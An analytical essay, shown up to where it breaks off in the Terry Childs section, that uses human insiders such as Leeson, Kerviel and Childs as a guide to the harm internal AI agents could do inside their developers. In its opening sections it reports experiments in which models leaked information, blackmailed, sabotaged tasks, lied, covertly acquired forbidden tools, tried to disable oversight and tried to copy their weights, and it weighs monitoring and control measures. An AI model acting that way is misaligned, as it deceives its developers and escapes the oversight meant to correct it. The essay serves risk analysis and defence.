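# Human insiders with privileged access as a guide to the harm AI agents could do inside their developers

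## What the comparison with human insiders is meant to show

An AI agent is a program in which a trained AI model uses tools to take actions over many steps, such as reading files, writing and running code, starting experiments and looking at the results. An internal AI agent does this work inside the company that developed it. Internal agents take over jobs that employees used to do, often with similar access. Some researchers and at least one large developer have therefore begun to treat them as insiders, the term security staff use for people whose access lets them do damage that a stranger could not. On this view, past cases of people misusing trusted access are evidence of what an AI agent could do if it acted against its developer's wishes, though the strength of that evidence depends on the claim it is used to support.

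### Harm from systems used only inside their developers

A powerful AI model can endanger the public before it has any customers, as METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, explains in its January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. Car makers crash-test a new car before they sell it because the danger falls on the people who will drive it, and hardly anyone drives it before the sale. With powerful AI, a test just before public release comes too late to prevent some harms. Thieves may take a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and run it themselves. Employees may secretly use the model for their own ends. Or the model may be misaligned, which means that it pursues something its developer or user did not intend. METR gives the examples of an agent that sabotages further AI research, copies its own weights off the company's hardware,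 or gathers human supporters by persuasion or coercion.

Developers can use a model internally for weeks or months before releasing it. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, note that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026. Before release, the internal model is usually more capable than anything on sale, and few outsiders examine it. Some staff may also work with a "helpful-only" variant, which lacks the safety filters of the public version.

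Delaney and colleagues expect serious harm to take the form of sabotage, catastrophic misuse (such as a large cyberattack or help with a bioweapon) or the theft of model weights. Sabotage is the least familiar of these. An agent that helps produce the training data or tests for the next model could corrupt that model too, so the damage could compound before anyone noticed. Theft of weights is harder to undo than the other two because the copy runs on someone else's machines, where none of the developer's safeguards apply.

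California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, in nearly identical words, require developers of the most advanced models to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to comparing models with human insiders, because it lists theft of weights and sabotage "carried out by models" among the insider threats that its signatories must guard against.

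Google DeepMind took the same approach in June 2026, when it published a plan for monitoring and containing its own agents. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026), the plan is based on the assumption that a powerful agent could be misaligned and actively try to evade oversight or copy a model out of the company. DeepMind made this assumption for security planning, and its own data do not show agents behaving that way. It analysed a million tasks by coding agents and attributed most of the incidents flagged so far to agents that misunderstood an instruction or pursued a goal too aggressively. DeepMind said at the time that truly dangerous autonomous agents had not yet arrived.

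### Insiders, privileged access and reference classes

Security specialists use the word "insider" in a wide and a narrow sense. In the wide sense, used in *Defining Insider Threats*, a page from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, an insider is anyone who has or had authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources. This includes all staff, as well as contractors and repair people. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, prefer the narrow sense, in which an insider is a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. The British government's authority on personnel security moved from a narrow definition to a wide one in 2023. The wide sense works better for a comparison of access because it separates having access from misusing it. Here, an insider is therefore someone whom an organisation has given access to its systems, money,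 information or premises, whatever that person does with it.

Martin and Mercer think a program can be an insider, and note that their definition works for AI if "entity" replaces "person". Delaney and colleagues reserve the term "insider threats" for employees and contractors and put agents under a separate heading, "autonomous AI misbehavior". The label matters little. The main question is whether an AI agent with access similar to a human insider's could do similar damage.

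Privileged access is access beyond that of an ordinary user. A network administrator can lock other people out, a trader can commit the firm's money, and an intelligence officer can read secret files. Five people show what such access can lead to. Nick Leeson and Jérôme Kerviel traded with their banks' money, Terry Childs had sole control of a city's network, and Aldrich Ames and Edward Snowden had access to state secrets. (*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer by Stix and colleagues on the internal use of AI, instead uses "privileged access" for the access that people or AI systems inside a company have to its unreleased model.) People who work on AI security disagree about how much privileged access agents need to be useful.

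A reference class is a set of past cases used to judge a new one. For example, an insurer might price a young driver's policy from the accident records of other young drivers. If the insurer's files hold only the worst crashes, the premium will be far too high, and if the new customer rides a motorcycle, car drivers' records may be a poor guide to his risk. Both problems arise when human insiders are used to judge AI agents, because the well-known insiders are known for doing great damage and an AI agent is not a person.

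### From spies and rogue traders to AI models

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, June 2026) makes the comparison most directly. The memo is from the AI Policy Network and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. It covers models used by US government agencies and their contractors rather than inside AI developers, but the argument has the same structure in both settings.

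The comparison starts from official American definitions of insider risk, which Pistillo and colleagues reduce to two elements. An insider has authorised access to information, networks, staff or other critical resources, and takes actions that can damage national security, "either intentionally or unintentionally". The definition does not require malice, so it covers officials who are careless or who believe their actions are righteous.

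Pistillo and colleagues argue that AI models now meet both conditions. Models have access, since the US military runs them on classified networks, and agents that its personnel build on the platform GenAI.mil may work with its most sensitive unclassified data. Models have also taken harmful actions in experiments, where researchers have seen them leak information, blackmail, sabotage tasks and try to copy their own weights. Researchers have also seen models secretly obtain forbidden tools, lie about what they had done and try to disable oversight, all of which would make an insider more dangerous or harder to catch. Models also make mistakes. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that the insider risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that people pose.

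To show what authorised access means in practice, the memo cites six people:

- Robert Hanssen, a senior official of the FBI, had access to counterintelligence files and shared them with an adversary state.
- Terry Childs was the principal engineer of San Francisco's fibre-optic network and denied others administrative control over parts of it.
- Edward Snowden had access to classified information as a contractor of the National Security Agency.
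- Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, sent classified reports and diplomatic cables to online news outlets.
- Harold Martin, an IT specialist at a defence contractor, kept classified material at his home and in his car.
- Ana Montes, the Defense Intelligence Agency's senior analyst on Cuba, had access to the identities of American covert agents.

Taking papers home is very different from handing counterintelligence to an adversary, and a network engineer who refuses to share control has disclosed nothing. The list illustrates the first element of the definition well, because all six had authorized access. But the definition's two elements only determine whether something counts as an insider risk, and a clerk who sends one confidential file to the wrong address also counts. "Functionally indistinguishable" is a much stronger phrase, since it suggests that the harm would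 be similar in size, frequency and course, which the definition does not support.

On the second element, Pistillo and colleagues caution that most of the misbehaviour comes from controlled tests designed to provoke it, and that a model that misbehaves there will not necessarily do so in real use. They still consider the tests reason enough to prepare, and point to occasional anomalies outside the laboratory. Martin and Mercer are more sceptical of what such tests reveal. In one test, a model that traded shares acted on an insider tip, although its prompt suggested that management disapproved, and then hid the real reason from its manager. They explain this without assuming a humanlike intention to deceive. In their account, the model followed its stated goal of making money and missed an implication that would be obvious to an employee who wants to keep the job. This objection does not remove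 AI models from the category, because the official definitions do not require intent. It matters more for predicting what models will do. Someone who lies to cover a theft has a reason to keep lying for years, but it is much less clear that a model that conceals something in one test would continue to do so.

The memo's practical complaint is that existing insider-risk programmes mostly define an insider as a person, so nobody has to apply them to AI models. Pistillo and colleagues want the US government to test models under adversarial conditions in the setting where they will work, monitor them continuously, and add controls that would hold even if a model evaded the tests and the monitoring.

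The memo draws on spies and leakers, while an essay by Q McCallum on the website of the publisher O'Reilly likens AI agents to rogue traders. McCallum calls the shared danger "Rogue Operator Threat". A rogue trader hides a loss, makes new trades to win the money back and loses more. The losses grow until someone not involved in the trading checks, and by then Nick Leeson's were large enough to bankrupt Barings Bank. McCallum imagines an agent that enters false sales orders into a company's records. The orders could go unnoticed until a budget review or a prospective investor's due diligence forced someone to check whether they were real.

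This adds a mechanism missing from the two-part definition, by which a small wrong becomes a large one. Damage grows with the time to detection, which runs from the first harmful act until someone able to stop it learns of it. The essay's remedies follow from this. Banks separate duties so that traders cannot log their own fake trades, and they make traders take holidays because a fraud that needs daily upkeep tends to surface when its author is away. For agents, McCallum proposes requiring human approval above a set number of orders an hour, and periodically replacing the agent or deleting its memory.

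The essay is weaker as evidence than as a warning. It is about companies in general, the agent with the false orders is hypothetical, and the real incidents it mentions, in which bots deleted emails and wiped a production database, were discovered immediately. So far, only the human cases involve concealed losses that build up over years.

### An existence proof, an estimate and a ceiling

The human cases might support any of three claims, and arguments about AI insiders easily slide from one to another.

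The most modest use of the comparison is as an existence proof that one trusted insider can do grave harm to an organisation. A single well-documented case is enough, provided the record traces the harm to the insider's access and not to a falling market or to managers who knew and did nothing. The claim extends to an AI agent only if the agent has the same kind of access and can perform the steps that turned that access into harm. Leeson had to place trades and also falsify the records of them, so an agent that can do only one of these could not repeat his fraud, however capable it is. An existence proof is a good answer to anyone who assumes that a serious organisation would always notice in time, but it does not show how often insiders do such harm.

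For an estimate of likely harm, frequency is essential. In its simplest form the calculation is

expected harm per year = N × p × H,

where N is the number of insiders with a given kind of access, p the chance that one of them misuses it in a given year, and H the average damage when that happens. Famous cases supply a few very large values of H and nothing else. Suppose that one insider causes a loss of $1 billion in ten years, and that nobody else with the same access causes any. If 10,000 people had that access, the expected harm was $10,000 per person per year. If only 100 had it, the figure is $1 million. The same scandal fits both, so an estimate needs a count of the people who never misused their access, and of the small and undiscovered incidents as well as the notorious ones.

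For AI agents, p is the chance that an agent attempts something harmful multiplied by the chance that the attempt gets past the safeguards. Records of human insiders cannot provide either number. Relevant evidence would include logs of observed misbehaviour, "honeypot" tests (staged chances to misbehave that an agent may believe are real), lists of the permissions that agents hold, and trials of the monitoring. Delaney and colleagues want developers to report all of these. DeepMind's million tasks are a start on the denominator, the number of tasks against which to count incidents.

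METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) went further. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR then examined the risk of a "rogue deployment", its term for agents that operate without any person knowing about it or having allowed it. It asked whether internal agents were capable of starting one, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards left them a chance. It judged that they plausibly could start a small one but lacked the means to make it highly robust against countermeasures, and it expected that robustness to increase substantially within months. Each company could have withdrawn silently and could redact its own non-public information, so the findings may be somewhat too favourable to them. METR also judged only what was plausible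 in a single month and did not estimate p.

The boldest claim is that an AI agent could do no more harm than the worst human insiders have done. A list of cases can't establish this, because the largest loss so far is only a lower bound on the largest possible loss. Establishing it would require finding out what limited the damage in each case and showing that the same thing would limit an agent. The limit might have been how long the damage went undetected, or the need for an outside party, such as a foreign intelligence service, to make use of what the insider took. Martin and Mercer hold that the insiders with the greatest potential for harm are those whom a capable outside actor recruits and directs. If they are right, an agent without such a partner might do much less harm than the worst human insiders, while an agent that could do the partner's share itself might do more.

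A developer can also estimate a ceiling on harm without using history, by listing everything an agent's access lets it copy, change, block or commit (its reach) and working out the worst that could follow. The estimate is only as good as the list, and it holds only while the agent stays within its permissions. Pistillo and colleagues cite experiments in which agents got around such limits by covertly acquiring forbidden tools.

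## Authority to trade: Nick Leeson at Barings and Jérôme Kerviel at Société Générale

A trader's privileged access is the authority to commit the firm's money. Nick Leeson and Jérôme Kerviel each had permission to make only low-risk trades. Leeson lost more than twice the capital of Barings, a London merchant bank over 230 years old, which collapsed in February 1995. Kerviel lost €4.9 billion at Société Générale, one of France's largest banks, which survived. The cases are worth comparing because Barings had hardly any working controls over its Singapore office, where Leeson worked, while Société Générale had many controls over its traders, and its staff mostly followed them.

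### Futures, margin and arbitrage

A future is a contract to buy or sell something on a fixed date at a price agreed today. Many futures track a stock index, such as Japan's Nikkei or Germany's DAX. Someone who buys index futures (a "long" position) gains when the index rises, and someone who sells them (a "short" position) gains when it falls. Neither pays the full value at the start. Both pay a deposit, called the initial margin, to the exchange's clearing house, which stands between buyers and sellers. Every day the clearing house collects cash from whoever has lost on that day's price movement, a demand known as a margin call. Suppose a bank buys futures on €1 billion worth of shares and puts down €50 million. If the index falls by 10 per cent, the bank loses €100 million, twice its deposit, and must pay it at once.

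Arbitrage means buying one asset and selling a nearly identical one at a slightly higher price. The two positions offset each other, so a general rise or fall in the market has little effect on their combined value. Since the profit on each trade is tiny, arbitrageurs trade in very large amounts. A directional position is a bet that prices will rise or fall, with nothing to offset it. One half of an arbitrage looks like a directional bet, so a supervisor has to see both halves to tell the difference.

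### Leeson ran both sides of the Singapore office

Leeson became general manager and head trader of Barings Futures Singapore in 1992. Barings let him trade only as part of "switching", arbitrage between the Singapore and Osaka futures exchanges. *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (Reserve Bank of Australia, 1995) summarises the official British inquiry, which found that his managers regarded switching as low-risk because it left no open positions. For two and a half years Leeson also took open positions in Nikkei and Japanese government bond futures on the same exchanges. He also sold Nikkei options without authority. The seller of an option receives a fee and must pay the buyer if the index moves past a set level, so the seller's loss can be unlimited.

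A trader's access was enough to take these positions, but hiding them required control of the records. Banks normally divide the work between a front office, which trades, and a back office, which confirms the trades with the other side, settles the payments and keeps the books. Splitting a task this way, so that the person who acts doesn't also record or check the act, is called segregation of duties. Leeson ran both offices in Singapore. He put his losses into an account numbered 88888, which he hid from London. The Herald also lists falsified reports to London, false trades and false accounting entries among his methods.

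Leeson's losses grew from more than £20 million by the end of 1993 to more than £200 million by the end of 1994, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Kenneth Clarke, told the British Parliament (Hansard, 1995). Barings' draft accounts for 1994 showed a pre-tax profit of £102 million, though. The group had about £350 million of capital at the end of 1994, and the Reserve Bank of Australia noted that Barings might have survived if someone had discovered the true loss then.

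In early 1995 Leeson was betting that the Nikkei would rise and would not swing widely, and that Japanese bond prices would fall. But the Nikkei fell from the middle of January, at times sharply, and lower interest rates pushed bond prices up. At one point in early February he had recovered all his losses since the new year. Then all his markets moved against him at once. Most of the net loss came in the last two weeks of February, with a quarter of the group's eventual gross losses on a single day. Losses totalled £827 million by 27 February, the day after Barings went into administration. Closing the remaining positions brought the total to £927 million.

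The falling market explains when Leeson's loss came and part of its size. But a real arbitrage position would have lost very little in the same fall, because gains on one half would have offset most of the losses on the other. The harm therefore came from what Leeson's access let him do, as an existence proof requires.

### Money from London

Leeson could hide a loss in his own books, but he still had to pay the exchanges in cash. Most of the cash came from London. Barings sent it without independently checking his requests or comparing them with a known trading position. Clarke told the Commons that if managers had examined the information that came with the requests, they should have discovered that it was meaningless.

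Managers in London generally believed they were lending to clients who traded through the Singapore office. On that assumption, the bank had lent clients more than £300 million against only about £31 million of collateral. The credit committee never formally reviewed these loans. Just before the collapse, the funding sent to Singapore had reached twice the group's capital, or roughly £700 million based on the capital recorded at the end of 1994.

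Leeson's authorised work makes some of this credulity easier to understand. It involved very large positions on exchanges in two countries and passed through four Barings subsidiaries, which appeared as clients in some trades and as in-house parties in others. Senior managers in London do not seem to have understood how much margin such a business should need. The Reserve Bank of Australia concluded that the authorised business camouflaged the unauthorised one, since managers expected large volumes and large requests for cash.

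An external limit might also have slowed the flow of money. British banks normally had to notify the Bank of England before taking on an exposure larger than 25 per cent of their capital. In 1993 the Bank of England gave Barings an informal exemption, and it took almost two years to reimpose the limit. The inquiry could not determine whether this delay contributed to the collapse.

### The warnings at Barings

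In August 1994, Barings' internal auditors reviewed the Singapore office. They identified many of its weaknesses and recommended that Leeson stop running the back office because he was also a trader. Barings did not carry out the recommendation. The bank might still have survived the loss it was carrying at the end of that year, so a new head of the back office would have had four months to ask about account 88888 before the losses grew large enough to destroy the bank, although nobody can know whether he would have asked.

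Leeson's reported profits were another warning. Managers at one point acknowledged that his arbitrage produced over 60 per cent of the revenue of the group's worldwide derivatives operations. Arbitrage that carries almost no risk should not normally earn so much, because competitors would copy it until the profit shrank. The inquiry's members thought that these profits deserved close attention long before the collapse. Instead, the profits probably protected Leeson, because managers had little incentive to question their most successful business.

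Barings' London office also had better information than its surprise suggests. Singapore's inspectors, Michael Lim and Nicky Tan, found that Baring Securities, another part of the group, received daily details of the margin calls on all of Barings' Singapore trades (Risk.net, *Baring Securities had full details of Leeson trades, says Singapore report*). The British inquiry found that some information on Leeson's hidden account had been available in London and that nobody had analysed it.

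One reason is that nobody was clearly responsible for supervising Leeson. He reported to different managers for different purposes, and no one at Barings accepted responsibility for his activities for the whole of 1994. The Singapore company's outside auditor, Coopers and Lybrand, called its controls satisfactory that year, even though Leeson was running both the front and back offices. Clarke remarked in Hansard that this opinion was hard to reconcile with the facts.

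The Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (July 1995) blamed Leeson's concealed trading and serious failures of control by Barings' management. Legal obstacles kept the board from seeing documents in Singapore, and Leeson declined to co-operate, so it could not establish his motives or whether he had acted alone. His solicitors disputed parts of the report's conclusions without giving details. A court in Singapore later sentenced him to six and a half years in prison, and he was released early, in 1999, after a diagnosis of colon cancer (Insterp, *Corporate Governance scandals*). The Dutch group ING bought Barings for £1 after the collapse.

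### Kerviel's positions, from €10 million to €49 billion

Kerviel joined Société Générale in 2000 in the middle office, which records traders' deals and carries out the first controls on them. He then worked as a trading assistant and became a junior trader in January 2005. This career history comes from the Cour d'appel de Paris's judgment on his dismissal, *Arrêt du 19 Décembre 2018* (2018).

Kerviel's desk sold clients turbo warrants, which are bets on an index or a share that end if the price touches a set level, and offset the risk with other trades. From July 2007 Kerviel also looked for mispriced turbos from competing banks and offset those with futures. The desk as a whole had a market risk limit of €125 million, within which traders could briefly hold small directional positions.

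The bank's internal inspectors traced what he did instead in Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), their final report. In July 2005 he built up an overnight position of about €10 million in shares of the insurer Allianz. His manager noticed it and reprimanded him informally, but missed the fictitious trades that Kerviel had begun to enter around that time to disguise it. His hidden positions in shares grew to about €140 million in 2006. The large bets, on futures for the DAX and other European indices, came in 2007:

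| Date | Hidden position in index futures |
|---|---|
| 24 January 2007 | about €850 million, short |
| End of February 2007 | €2.6 billion, short |
| End of March 2007 | about €5.5 billion, short |
| 30 June 2007 | €28 billion, short |
| 31 October 2007 | €30 billion, short |
| 18 January 2008 | €49 billion, long |

The last position was 392 times the desk's limit. It was also about one and a half times the bank's own equity, which stood at €31.3 billion at the end of 2007. Between June and October Kerviel had closed his first large position and built a second, which he closed before the year ended. The fall in share prices had by then earned the bank €1.5 billion that it did not know about. In January 2008 he reversed his bet and bought futures, and prices fell again. The bank discovered the position on 20 January, sold it over the next three days and lost €6.4 billion. The famous figure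 for the whole fraud is the difference between the two results:

€6.4 billion lost in January 2008 − €1.5 billion gained in 2007 = €4.9 billion.

### How a huge position looked small

The desk's limit applied to its net position, meaning purchases minus sales, as the bank's computers recorded them. Kerviel could not remove his real trades from those records because they had taken place on exchanges, but he could add trades that had never happened. If he had bought futures worth €30 billion, he could enter a fictitious sale of €29.95 billion, and the system would show a net position of €50 million, well within the limit. The inspectors identified 947 fictitious trades that, on paper, cancelled out his market risk and unrealised gains or losses.

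The difficulty with a fictitious trade is that sooner or later someone asks the other side to confirm it or pay. Kerviel picked trades that the bank checked late, and cancelled them before the check. He then entered new ones. He had several ways to gain time:

- Traders could name the other side as "pending" while details were missing. Such a trade counted at once in the front-office system, from which the risk figures came, but did not pass through to the back office and the accounts.
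- A trade with ClickOptions, a subsidiary of the bank, needed no confirmation. Staff compared the two companies' records only once a month.
- A trade could have a start date more than a month away. By market custom, the two sides confirmed such trades only a few days before that date.

Kerviel also had to hide his gains and losses, so he entered 115 pairs of fictitious trades, each a purchase and a sale of the same quantity at different prices. On 1 March 2007, for example, he recorded a purchase of 2,266,500 shares in the company SolarWorld at €63 each and a sale of the same number at €53. The pair left no position in the shares but produced a fictitious loss of €22.7 million to offset a real gain. He used a third method at least nine times, entering a "provision", a correction to the calculated value of his trades. Trading assistants were supposed to enter provisions, but the computer did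 not stop traders from doing so, and the bank checked provisions only at the end of the month.

When control staff asked questions, Kerviel lied, and seven times he supported the lie with a forged e-mail. The inspectors thought that keeping up the deception was probably a major workload for him, on top of his real job.

The inspectors found no sign that Kerviel took money directly out of the bank, but he did include part of his hidden gains in his official results. Those results were €43 million for 2007, six times the 2006 figure, and €25 million of that supposedly came from trading in competitors' turbos. The inspectors reconstructed the turbo business trade by trade and could explain only about €3 million of that €25 million. Better official results meant a bigger bonus, and Kerviel, who had received €60,000 for 2006, had asked for €600,000 for 2007, according to Société Générale's *Progress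 report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008), which contains the inspectors' interim findings.

The inspectors were less sure that Kerviel had worked alone. In February 2008 they had seen no sign of an accomplice, but by May they had found that a trading assistant had entered almost 15 per cent of the fictitious trades. On 31 December 2007 the assistant had also sent Kerviel an e-mail whose subject line gave the value as "+ EUR 1,464,129,513", close to the hidden gain that the inspectors later worked out. The assistant belonged to a department independent of the traders and was supposed to provide a first check on Kerviel. The inspectors could not question him because of the criminal investigation, so they left the matter to the courts. In 2012 the appeal judges called Kerviel the "sole creator, inventor and user" of the fraudulent system, according to DW's *Kerviel's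 sentence upheld* (2012).

### Why checks done by the book failed

The inspectors found very few cases in which control staff had broken a procedure. The procedures mostly required them to find and eliminate discrepancies between two sets of records. When they found one, they asked Kerviel about it, and their task was complete once he have an explanation or cancelled the trade and the discrepancy disappeared. The procedures didn't require staff to verify what he said or inform a superior, so they generally did neither, even when the amounts were very large. In June 2007 the accounts department found differences of €1.1 billion and €0.5 billion between the books of the bank and those of ClickOptions, and accepted the explanation that someone had entered the wrong counterparty. In May of that year the middle office had noticed that one of his fictitious trades was due to mature on a Saturday.

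Kerviel also varied his methods, so that the questions came from different people. Each of them saw a few odd trades, and no one had the job of collecting them all. The bank also lacked some checks that would probably have exposed the fraud, such as controls on cancelled trades and on trades with a distant start date. Kerviel depended on both kinds of trade.

Kerviel's real futures, like Leeson's, required cash deposits that could be traced. From April 2007 his trading accounted on average for a quarter of the net deposits that his division owed to its clearing broker in Frankfurt, and in early November the share reached 60 per cent. But the back office paid the broker one sum a day for everybody, and its task was to check that the broker's total agreed with the bank's. The broker's daily statement broke the total down by account, but nobody had instructions to study the breakdown, and the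 middle office did not know that one of the accounts belonged to Kerviel's operation alone. A monthly spreadsheet showed what each operation's deposits cost, but it went only to a manager five levels above him, who was too senior to examine it in detail. The inspectors noted that the daily totals, unlike the breakdown, would not have exposed him before mid-January 2008.

Kerviel's managers had the best chance of catching him. His direct manager left in January 2007, and nobody replaced him for two and a half months. During this period Kerviel's position grew to €5.5 billion, and in March he approved the results of his main portfolio himself. The next manager had no trading experience and did not regularly check the list of the day's trades, which would have allowed him to detect the fraud. He did check that the desk's net position stayed within its limit, but Kerviel's fictitious trades always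 kept it there.

Other warnings came from outside the desk. Eurex, the exchange where Kerviel traded DAX futures, sent the bank two letters of inquiry in November 2007. One mentioned that he had bought 6,000 contracts, worth nearly €1.2 billion, within two hours. The compliance department passed Kerviel's explanation to his manager to verify, but the manager did not react. The bank's own brokerage subsidiary had begun examining the growing business of a desk that Kerviel used, but postponed contacting the parent bank until it had finished. A more senior manager urged Kerviel four times to take a holiday. Kerviel kept citing his father's death as a reason not to, and the manager accepted this. Compulsory leave, which McCallum recommends as a safeguard, would have forced him to hand his fictitious trades over to someone else.

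Published counts of the missed warnings differ because they cover different things. The inspectors defined an alert as any e-mail exchange in which control staff raised an anomaly in Kerviel's trades. They found 74 alerts, of which 39 had a direct link to the fraud, 25 had an indirect link and 10 had no established link. The interim report included one more alert, which they later removed, so a count based on the earlier list would be 75. These totals exclude the letters from Eurex and the arguments about holidays, which did not fit the definition. The 39 directly linked alerts are the fairest measure of missed chances, because the inspectors thought that investigating them further could have uncovered the fraud, as happened with one of them.

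Even the figure of 39 is easier to interpret with hindsight. Staff who monitored market risk raised 25 of the 74 alerts and attributed them to recurring problems with the recording of trades. Honest traders presumably had these problems too. The more alerts Kerviel's colleagues set off, the less he would have stood out at the time, and the less surprising it is that staff accepted his answers.

### The calculation that exposed him

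At the end of December 2007, eight fictitious trades with ClickOptions were hiding most of Kerviel's gains for the year. They did not appear in the daily report on counterparty risk, the risk that the other side of a trade fails to pay, because ClickOptions was part of the Société Générale group. On 2 January he asked the middle office to replace ClickOptions with Baader, a small outside broker. The bank's systems then treated the trades as an enormous exposure to Baader, which had no agreement to provide collateral.

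On 7 January the risk department's daily figures showed the exposure, which was so large that staff suspected an error. The next day a colleague from the support team asked Kerviel about it, and she later admitted that she had not understood his answer. On the evening of 9 January he cancelled the eight trades. The alert disappeared from the next day's figures, and the risk department closed the case. Events up to this point had followed the same pattern as throughout 2007.

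But at 11:47 on 8 January, some 32 hours before the cancellation, the back office had sent the data to the accounts department, which needed it to calculate how much capital the bank had to hold in case its counterparties failed to pay. The results came out on 15 January and showed that the eight trades had added about €3 billion to the risk-weighted total used to calculate that requirement. The cancellation did not help Kerviel, because the accountants were closing the books for the end of December, when the trades had been in force, and still needed to know how to treat them.

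Kerviel told them that another unit had approved the way he had recorded the trades, but that unit found no trace of the approval. By a meeting on 17 January, he had learned that the problem was the missing collateral agreement, and he now said that the real counterparty was Deutsche Bank. That would have reduced the figure to about €390 million. On 18 January he supplied forged e-mails as proof. By then the matter had reached managers in his own division, and one of them, who could not follow the e-mailed explanations, went to his desk and kept asking questions. Société Générale then contacted the Deutsche Bank trader, who had not dealt with Kerviel for a year. By 20 January the bank had found the €49 billion position.

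The accountants' task made the difference, as they had no better training in detecting fraud than the people Kerviel had put off for a year. They had to produce a number and could not do so until they understood the trades, whereas the middle office could stop once a suspicious trade was gone. The accountants also worked from a copy of the records that Kerviel could no longer change.

### What his superiors knew, and what the courts decided

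Kerviel has never denied hiding his positions. He argues that his managers should have been aware of them, a claim the bank has always rejected (Jarry and Landauro, *Top French court rejects final appeal by SocGen rogue trader*). He has also alleged that his superiors did know, according to Arab News' *French ‘rogue trader’ Kerviel loses bid for retrial* (2018).

The inspectors concluded that neither Kerviel's superiors nor his colleagues knew of his methods or the size of his positions. But they did confirm part of what he claimed. From November 2004, he and his manager exchanged e-mails about directional bets that Kerviel opened and closed within a day. The manager tolerated these bets although they had nothing to do with Kerviel's assignment, and the inspectors thought this had helped Kerviel operate more freely. Their finding about the superiors needs some caution because the inspectors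 worked for the bank, which was seeking damages from Kerviel, and because they could not interview the manager who had supervised him until January 2007.

The criminal courts also concluded that Société Générale did not know of Kerviel's abuse. His conviction implies this because, in French law, an employer who knows of the abuse cannot be the victim of a breach of trust. In October 2010 a Paris court convicted him of breach of trust, forgery and entering false data into a computer system. It sentenced him to five years in prison, two suspended, banned him for life from working in financial markets and ordered him to repay the entire loss of €4,915,610,154. The Cour d'appel de Paris upheld the judgment in its *Arrêt rendu le 24 octobre 2012* (2012). In March 2014 France's highest court, the Cour de cassation, let the conviction stand.

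The courts were much more favourable to Kerviel on damages. The Cour de cassation quashed the award because the appeal court had found faults on the bank's part but ignored them when it assessed the loss (Le Club des juristes, 2016). A second appeal court, in Versailles, cut the damages to €1 million in September 2016. It found that the bank's "multiple faults" had played "a major and decisive role" (Mediapart, *French court slashes SocGen trader Jérôme Kerviel's damages to bank*). Two years later, judges refused to reopen the criminal case because Kerviel had presented no new facts (Jarry and Landauro, 2018). He had served a few months of his sentence in 2014.

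The most recent ruling concerned Kerviel's dismissal. In June 2016 an employment tribunal found it unjustified and awarded him more than €450,000. The Cour d'appel de Paris reversed this in December 2018, holding that he had committed serious misconduct and that the bank's failings did not excuse it. But the court refused the bank's request to class his conduct in the gravest category, which requires an intention to harm the employer, because the evidence showed only that he had pursued money and a career.

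The courts thus attributed the fraud to Kerviel and much of its growth to the bank. His case shows that one trader could cause a €4.9 billion loss without the bank knowingly letting him, but it shows this only for a bank that overlooked dozens of alerts.

### Separate records and separate evidence

Leeson ran the back office at Barings, so he controlled the records of his own trades. Barings could have dealt with this by following its auditors' advice to put someone else in charge. Société Générale already had separate middle and back offices, and its risk and accounts departments were also independent of the traders, so Kerviel had to deceive the people who controlled his records. He still concealed his trades for about two and a half years, as long as Leeson did. The separation forced him to cancel and replace trades continually and to answer questions from many people, and one of the separate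 departments eventually caught him.

Segregation of duties failed at Société Générale because the checkers relied on Kerviel for their evidence. The system calculated his risk from trades he entered, and when the figures looked wrong, he was usually the one who explained them. A developer that lets an AI agent edit the logs of its own actions puts the agent in Leeson's position. If reviewers can see accurate logs but settle their doubts by asking the agent what it was doing, the agent's position is closer to Kerviel's.

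Both banks could have got better evidence from people the trader did not control. The exchanges and clearing brokers knew what each man had really bought and sold, and their demands for cash were genuine even when the trader's records were false. A supposed counterparty could also have said whether a trade existed. In July 2007 Kerviel forwarded to control staff two e-mails he had forged in the name of a Deutsche Bank employee. A call to that employee would probably have raised the alarm half a year before Kerviel built up the position that lost €6.4 billion.

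## Sole control of a system: Terry Childs and San Francisco's network

Leeson and Kerviel could continue only while their managers did not know what they were doing. Terry Childs's manager knew for more than a year that Childs was the only person who could administer San Francisco's new computer network, and left him in charge of it. When the city reassigned Childs in July 2008, he refused to hand over control, and for twelve days nobody else had administrative access. The network kept running the whole time, but the danger was that the city could not remove Childs without putting it at risk.

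### How access narrowed to one man

Childs is one of the six insiders whom Pistillo and colleagues cite. San Francisco hired him in 2003 as principal network engineer of DTIS, the department that provided computer services to all the city's other departments. The fullest account of what he did is the California Court of Appeal's *The People v. Terry Childs* (2013), which upheld his conviction. Childs admitted much of this conduct at his trial, though he disputed what it amounted to.

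In 2005 DTIS put Childs in charge of building FiberWAN, a fibre-optic network that would give most city departments email, internet access and a connection to their databases. It was faster and cheaper to run than the old system. Childs had lobbied to do the work himself instead of leaving it to Cisco, which made the equipment. The five core routers, the devices that direct traffic, were spread across three places so that if one failed, the others would take over its traffic. This backup worked in March 2008, when a fire cut the power to two of the routers.

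City employees could use FiberWAN without special rights, but running it required administrative access. Administrators could log in to the routers, find faults, connect new departments and change the configurations, which are the instructions that make the network's devices work. Because so much depends on this access, organisations typically give it to several engineers.

San Francisco did so at first. All the network engineers could see the configurations, and both Childs and his assistant, Glacier Ybanez, used the password. Then Ybanez spent many months on another assignment, and Childs worked on FiberWAN alone. When Ybanez returned in March or April 2007, the old password no longer worked and the backup configurations were no longer on a server that other engineers could use. Childs testified that his manager, Herbert Tong, had told him to take FiberWAN off that server so that no unskilled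 person could modify it. Childs refused to give Ybanez the new password because Ybanez might reveal it to management. Ybanez replied that he would reveal it if management asked, since the password did not belong to him.

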